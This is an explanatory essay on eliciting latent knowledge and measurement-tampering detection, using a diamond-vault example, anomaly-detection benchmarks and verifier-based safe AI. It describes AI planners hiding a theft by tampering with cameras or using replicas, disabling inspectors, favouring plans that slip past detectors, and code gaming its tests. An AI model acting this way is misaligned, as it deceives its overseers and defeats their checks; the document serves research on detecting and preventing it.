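The vault is a building full of sensors and machinery. People don't know how to operate it well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI system runs it. A learned predictor takes the camera footage so far and a candidate plan, which is a sequence of actions for the machinery. It outputs a predicted video of what the camera would show if the system carried out the plan. People rate these videos, and the developers train another model to imitate the ratings. The system then searches for plans whose predicted videos get high ratings.

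People can follow a simple plan, such as closing a door in front of the thief, but they have to judge more complicated plans by the video. One of these plans might end with a replica on the pedestal, or with a camera that shows a picture of the diamond. The predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, so people approve the plan even though the real diamond will be gone.

In the generated robot videos with false successes, a real camera would have shown the gripper miss. In the vault, every predicted frame matches what the camera later records. The courier's engineers found the faulty stage by comparing predictions with logs, but the same comparison would find no error in the vault because its log comes from that camera.

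The system can choose a plan that hides the loss of the diamond without aiming to deceive anyone. Suppose it considers 50 plans that protect the diamond and 200 that lose it but leave the camera showing a diamond. All 250 get the top rating, so a random choice among them loses the diamond 80% of the time. A weaker system that considers only simple plans might find ten that protect the diamond and none that hide a theft. Testing the weaker system would then give no warning about the stronger one.

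### Why more cameras do not settle it

With more cameras, a plan has to fool all of them, but a single trick can do that. A good replica of the diamond looks real on every camera in the room, and a change to the computer that stores the recordings can falsify all of them. The chances of fooling each camera are therefore not independent. If they were, a plan with a 10% chance of fooling each camera would fool ten cameras only once in ten billion attempts. The search also favours plans that fool every camera.

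Christiano and colleagues think installing many independent sensors is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it. It may stop working once the system can carry out sophisticated enough plans, and nobody can be sure in advance when that will happen. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. Sending a person to look could fail in the same way in the worst case, because the system could incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

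### A value head trained on the same ratings

Developers could skip the video and train a value head to predict the rating directly from the plan. Suppose reviewers approve 100 plans, and the diamond is safe in 90 of them. A value head that fits the approvals perfectly outputs 1 for all 100, which overestimates the average chance that the diamond is safe, 0.9. Training on ratings of real rather than predicted footage wouldn't correct this, because reviewers would also approve a real video of a replica.

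Christiano and colleagues note that a more realistic vault might find plans using a value function and tree search, and that the same concern would apply to each of these learned models. They add that the problem is almost the same for agents without a world model.

One advantage of the predicted video is that people can watch it again. If the developers learn that thieves use replicas, they can recheck the approved videos and reject any in which something briefly blocks the view of the pedestal. A value head's output contains nothing to re-examine, so the developers would have to collect ratings under the new standard and retrain the value head.

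### Asking the predictor what happened

The predictor presumably has to represent tampering somewhere in its network to forecast what a camera will show after someone has tampered with it. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding an output, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The problem of getting honest answers from the reporter is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

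Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer. They hope it will learn to translate the predictor's internal representation into answers. For example, if the predictor represents what is at each point in the room, the reporter could search those points for the diamond. Christiano and colleagues call such a reporter a direct translator. But the reporter could instead become what they call a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted video.

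Both reporters give the same answers in training because people judge those cases correctly. When a plan hides a theft, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there. If the training answers contain human mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising reporters that use a lot of computation, because simulating a person's reasoning may take longer than reading off what the predictor has already computed. They find cases where this and their other remedies could fail. If they had to handle a powerful system at short notice, they would train many different reporters and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. This is similar to using the lowest estimate from several value heads, and it also fails if all the reporters or heads make the same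 mistake.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that feedback on an agent's answers alone can't guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is always correct during training. They define an honest agent as one that reports its own beliefs. In one example, an AI weather reporter receives measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and has to say whether the sun was shining. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so they can't directly reward the agent for being right about it.

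The theorem covers any training method that doesn't favor some agents over others when all of them perform optimally under every change in conditions. Such a method may produce an agent that predicts how evaluators will judge its answers. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the network's internal computations as well as its answers.

Friedl and colleagues also point out that access to the same data may not be enough for a reviewer. A drone might send its operator the distance measurements from its laser scanner. The operator sees every number the drone uses but, unlike the drone, can't turn them into shapes. An auditor who reads a rollout of such measurements has the same difficulty.

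In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) try to make better use of flawed feedback by adding a description of the evaluator to each training example, then describing a stricter evaluator when the model is in use. In one experiment, a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was correct. Training rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers, and the size of the reward depended on how easily the described evaluator could be swayed. Afterwards, the researchers described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which the model had never seen in training.

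The model's accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for models trained without the descriptions. But in three of the nine training runs, the model kept agreeing out of habit. In the vault, developers could similarly describe what each reviewer could see, then ask the model what rating a reviewer who sees everything would give. That would be a much harder test, because the model would have to generalise from ordinary reviewers to one who can't be fooled.

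### Detecting tampered measurements

Researchers can also look inside the predictor for signs of tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a related method that flags outputs a network seems to produce by an unusual internal process. However, the paper's main tests concern hidden triggers planted in networks, not altered measurements.

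*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on a Python version of the vault, taken from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). In this version, the vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check whether the shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond".

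In one example, the robber's code removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard. Earlier code has replaced the functions that report the shine and the description, so all three measurements still indicate a diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the diamond is there.

The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements from the code. The detector must then separate real positives from fake ones without labels that distinguish them, though it has a trusted set of simple programs in which tampering never occurs. Its score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 0.5.

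The best detector in both studies relies on failed tampering. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third doesn't, something has interfered with at least one of them. The researchers train a probe on the model's internal activations to recognise such cases, and the probe then also detects tampering that made all three measurements falsely indicate a diamond. Daniels and colleagues measured scores of 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on a collection of stories in which an AI system may deceive an auditor about its profits. The same method scored 0.95 and 0.86 in 2023, but Daniels and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets directly, since differences in the underlying models may explain the gap.

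A score of 0.985 could mean, for example, that the detector catches 94% of fake positives and wrongly rejects 6% of real ones. Roger and colleagues' untrusted training data contain about four real positives for every fake one. At that ratio, 100 of every 500 plans that pass the measurements would hide a theft. The detector would reject 94 of those 100 plans and 24 of the other 400. Of the 382 plans left, 6 would hide a theft, so the share of plans hiding a theft would fall from 20% to about 1.6%.

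That calculation assumes that nobody has searched for plans the detector misses. The benchmark's developers wrote the tampering examples and kept them fixed. A planner whose plans must pass the detector would favour the six thefts that got through, just as a policy favours states that a value head overrates.

The best detector also works only if some tampering attempts fail visibly. Daniels and colleagues' own method doesn't use measurements from the untrusted programs. It trains two classifiers to agree on the trusted programs and to disagree confidently about some of the untrusted ones. Since tampering in this benchmark only makes bad outcomes look good, the developers know to trust the classifier that reports a bad outcome. The method came within 0.01 of the best score on the vault, and it might work against a system that never leaves traces of failed tampering.

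Other tests have gone less well. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many detectors of unusual internal activity. Some worked very well on particular tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers conclude that such methods may suit low-stakes uses but need to improve before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones.

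Roger and colleagues got a similar result on a task closer to ordinary software work. In one of their datasets, a program can pass its tests without being correct. For example, a function that should add two numbers might double the first one instead and still pass the tests 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No detector closed much of the gap between the simple baselines and a classifier trained on the true answers. The models were also poor at predicting the test results, so their activations may have contained little for a detector to find.

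### Replacing the viewer with a verifier

In the diamond vault example, a person looks at a predicted outcome and decides whether it is acceptable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes making this check mathematically. In this approach, a world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines what must not happen, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification.

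For the courier, the specification might be that the van always stops before a pedestrian crossing if someone is on it. The verifier would check every situation the world model allows. A complete proof would rule out every failure within that model, including rare ones that a person watching a thousand rollouts could miss.

The world model should cover all effects that matter to the specification, and where possible it should allow for a wider range of outcomes than can really happen. Suppose the van's braking distance varies between 25 and 35 metres. A model that always predicts 30 metres could be used to prove that the van stops in time when, on a wet day, it would not. If the model allows any distance from 20 to 40 metres, a proof that the van always stops in time also holds in reality. However, the verifier may then reject some safe plans.

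The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan of 100 steps has at most a 0.1% chance of causing harm in the model, and that the model misplaces at most 0.1% of the probability at each step. By Lobel and Parr's method of counting overlap, the model's errors could add up to 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The real chance of harm could therefore be as high as about 9.6%. Almost all of that comes from possible errors in the model, so a tighter proof would hardly lower it.

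### From a black box to a model that people write

The specification should require that the diamond stay on the pedestal, because a proof that the camera will show a diamond does not rule out the theft. The world model therefore needs a variable for the diamond's position, and an auditor needs a reason to believe that this variable matches the real diamond's position.

Developers could train a black-box network to predict the variables in the specification directly. People could see whether it predicted harm without being able to follow how it reached the prediction. For example, suppose the developers want to know whether a chess program can lose within five moves. They could train a network to predict the board after each move, which is much easier than learning to play well, and measure its error rate on new positions. A verifier could then check every five-move sequence in the learned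 model, whereas human opponents would find only the weaknesses they think of. During real games, the developers could stop the program whenever the board differed from the prediction.

An average error rate doesn't rule out exploitation, because a strong program might steer towards the few positions where the network is wrong. In the vault example, the developers also lack correct training labels for the cases that matter most, because they can label the diamond's location only when they know it. The network may therefore learn to predict what people believe about the diamond, as the human simulator does.

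At the other end of the range, people write the world model themselves, perhaps with help from language models. They name each variable and state each rule separately, so a locksmith can check the rule for the door and an engineer the rule for the camera. If the verifier uses only these rules, correcting one changes the result, as it did for the courier's engineers. Reviewers are then also checking what the verifier uses, whereas pictures decoded from MuZero might show information that its value head does not use.

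A compromise is to train a network on raw sensor data and then extract readable variables from it. That requires solving much the same problem as training an honest reporter, because someone has to show that each extracted variable means what its name suggests.

### How capable the world model has to be

Critics object that a world model good enough to check a powerful AI system would have to be nearly as capable as that system. Whether the diamond stays in the vault may depend on the guards' loyalty, a flaw in the alarm software or a new way of making replicas, so predicting it could require predicting much of the world. If developers train a large network to serve as this model, it will probably be as hard to read as the system it checks. If they could make an equally capable model that was readable, they would already have solved the main problem, and people could inspect its predictions.

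Supporters reply that the world model needs to predict only the variables in the specification, and only for the outputs the AI system can produce. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise states that the model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and the setting. Engineers can already show that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the whole climate, and that a program will finish within a time limit without predicting who will use it.

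The critics can answer that existing tools already handle these examples. The proposal is useful only if a limited world model could check important cases that existing tools can't. Drug design may be one such case. A detailed model of the human body might show whether a proposed chemical is poisonous without including anything about politics or software. Such a model would be very hard to build, but it wouldn't need to match the general abilities of the system that designed the drug.

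The reply is convincing when harm can occur only through a few known routes. For the vault, a verifier might prove that the AI system can never send a command to the camera. That proof would need only a fairly simple model of the building's network, and it would rule out one kind of tampering, though not the use of a replica. Proving that nobody will steal the diamond requires a model of what thieves can do, and the critics' objection is much stronger in that case. Developers can sometimes make a problem easier to verify by limiting the system's outputs, for example by letting it lock doors but not open them.

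### Whether people judge predictions well

When a verifier can't check an outcome, a person has to review the predicted consequences. The experiments on Go, robots and language agents tested predictors more than the people who review their predictions, so they provide only indirect evidence about reviewers.

Human raters spotted many faulty interactions in Li and colleagues' robot videos, but Go players studied KataGo's lines for years without noticing that it misjudged rings of stones. People may therefore be good at recognising visible faults but poor at noticing that a prediction omits the crucial move.

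A realistic simulation could also make people too confident. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026), in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a Stanford University policy brief, call this the visual plausibility trap. A generated building can look solid even though the model has not calculated whether it would stand. They argue that convincing demonstrations should not decide whether a system is approved for high-stakes use. The warning is reasonable, but measuring the effect on reviewers would take an experiment with people.

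In such an experiment, researchers could give the same plans to three groups. One group would see only a value estimate, another only a predicted video, and the third both. Everyone would estimate each plan's chance of success, and the researchers would compare the answers with real outcomes. Some plans should have realistic but wrong videos, and others should have correct videos that leave out the harm.

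As with the automatic judges of robot video, the researchers would also need to score reviewers' decisions on good and bad plans separately. If the group with videos approved more plans of both kinds, the videos would have made people more trusting without making them better judges.

### Tests for safety-critical use

Objective tests of the world model would make reviewers less dependent on how a prediction looks. According to Zhang and colleagues, as of July 2026 no benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging whether a world model is fit for safety-critical use. Older video benchmarks measure picture quality, smoothness and how well the video matches the request. Newer ones test physical common sense or usefulness for robots, but a model can score well and still reason poorly about physics or perform poorly when conditions change. The lack of adequate benchmarks is also an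 obstacle for Guaranteed Safe AI wherever it relies on a learned model of the physical world, because the guarantee needs a trustworthy limit on the model's errors.

The brief also warns against using one world model both to train a system and to test it. Suppose the model underestimates how easily a car skids in the rain. A car trained in it may learn to drive too fast, and the same model will give it a good score. A proof based on that model would have the same fault. Testing the car in a separately built simulator could reveal the problem, unless its developers made the same mistake.

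Independent testing may be difficult to arrange. A public agency buying a self-driving shuttle must know how it behaves in rare and dangerous situations, and simulation is often the only practical way to test many of them. But the most useful simulator often belongs to the vendor, because it depends on private details of the shuttle's sensors and known failures. If the vendor also chooses the test conditions, the agency may see only situations the shuttle handles well. Zhang and colleagues recommend that someone other than the developer run the evaluation and set its conditions. Until better methods exist, they want safety rules to keep requiring rigorous field tests, with monitoring and incident reports after deployment.
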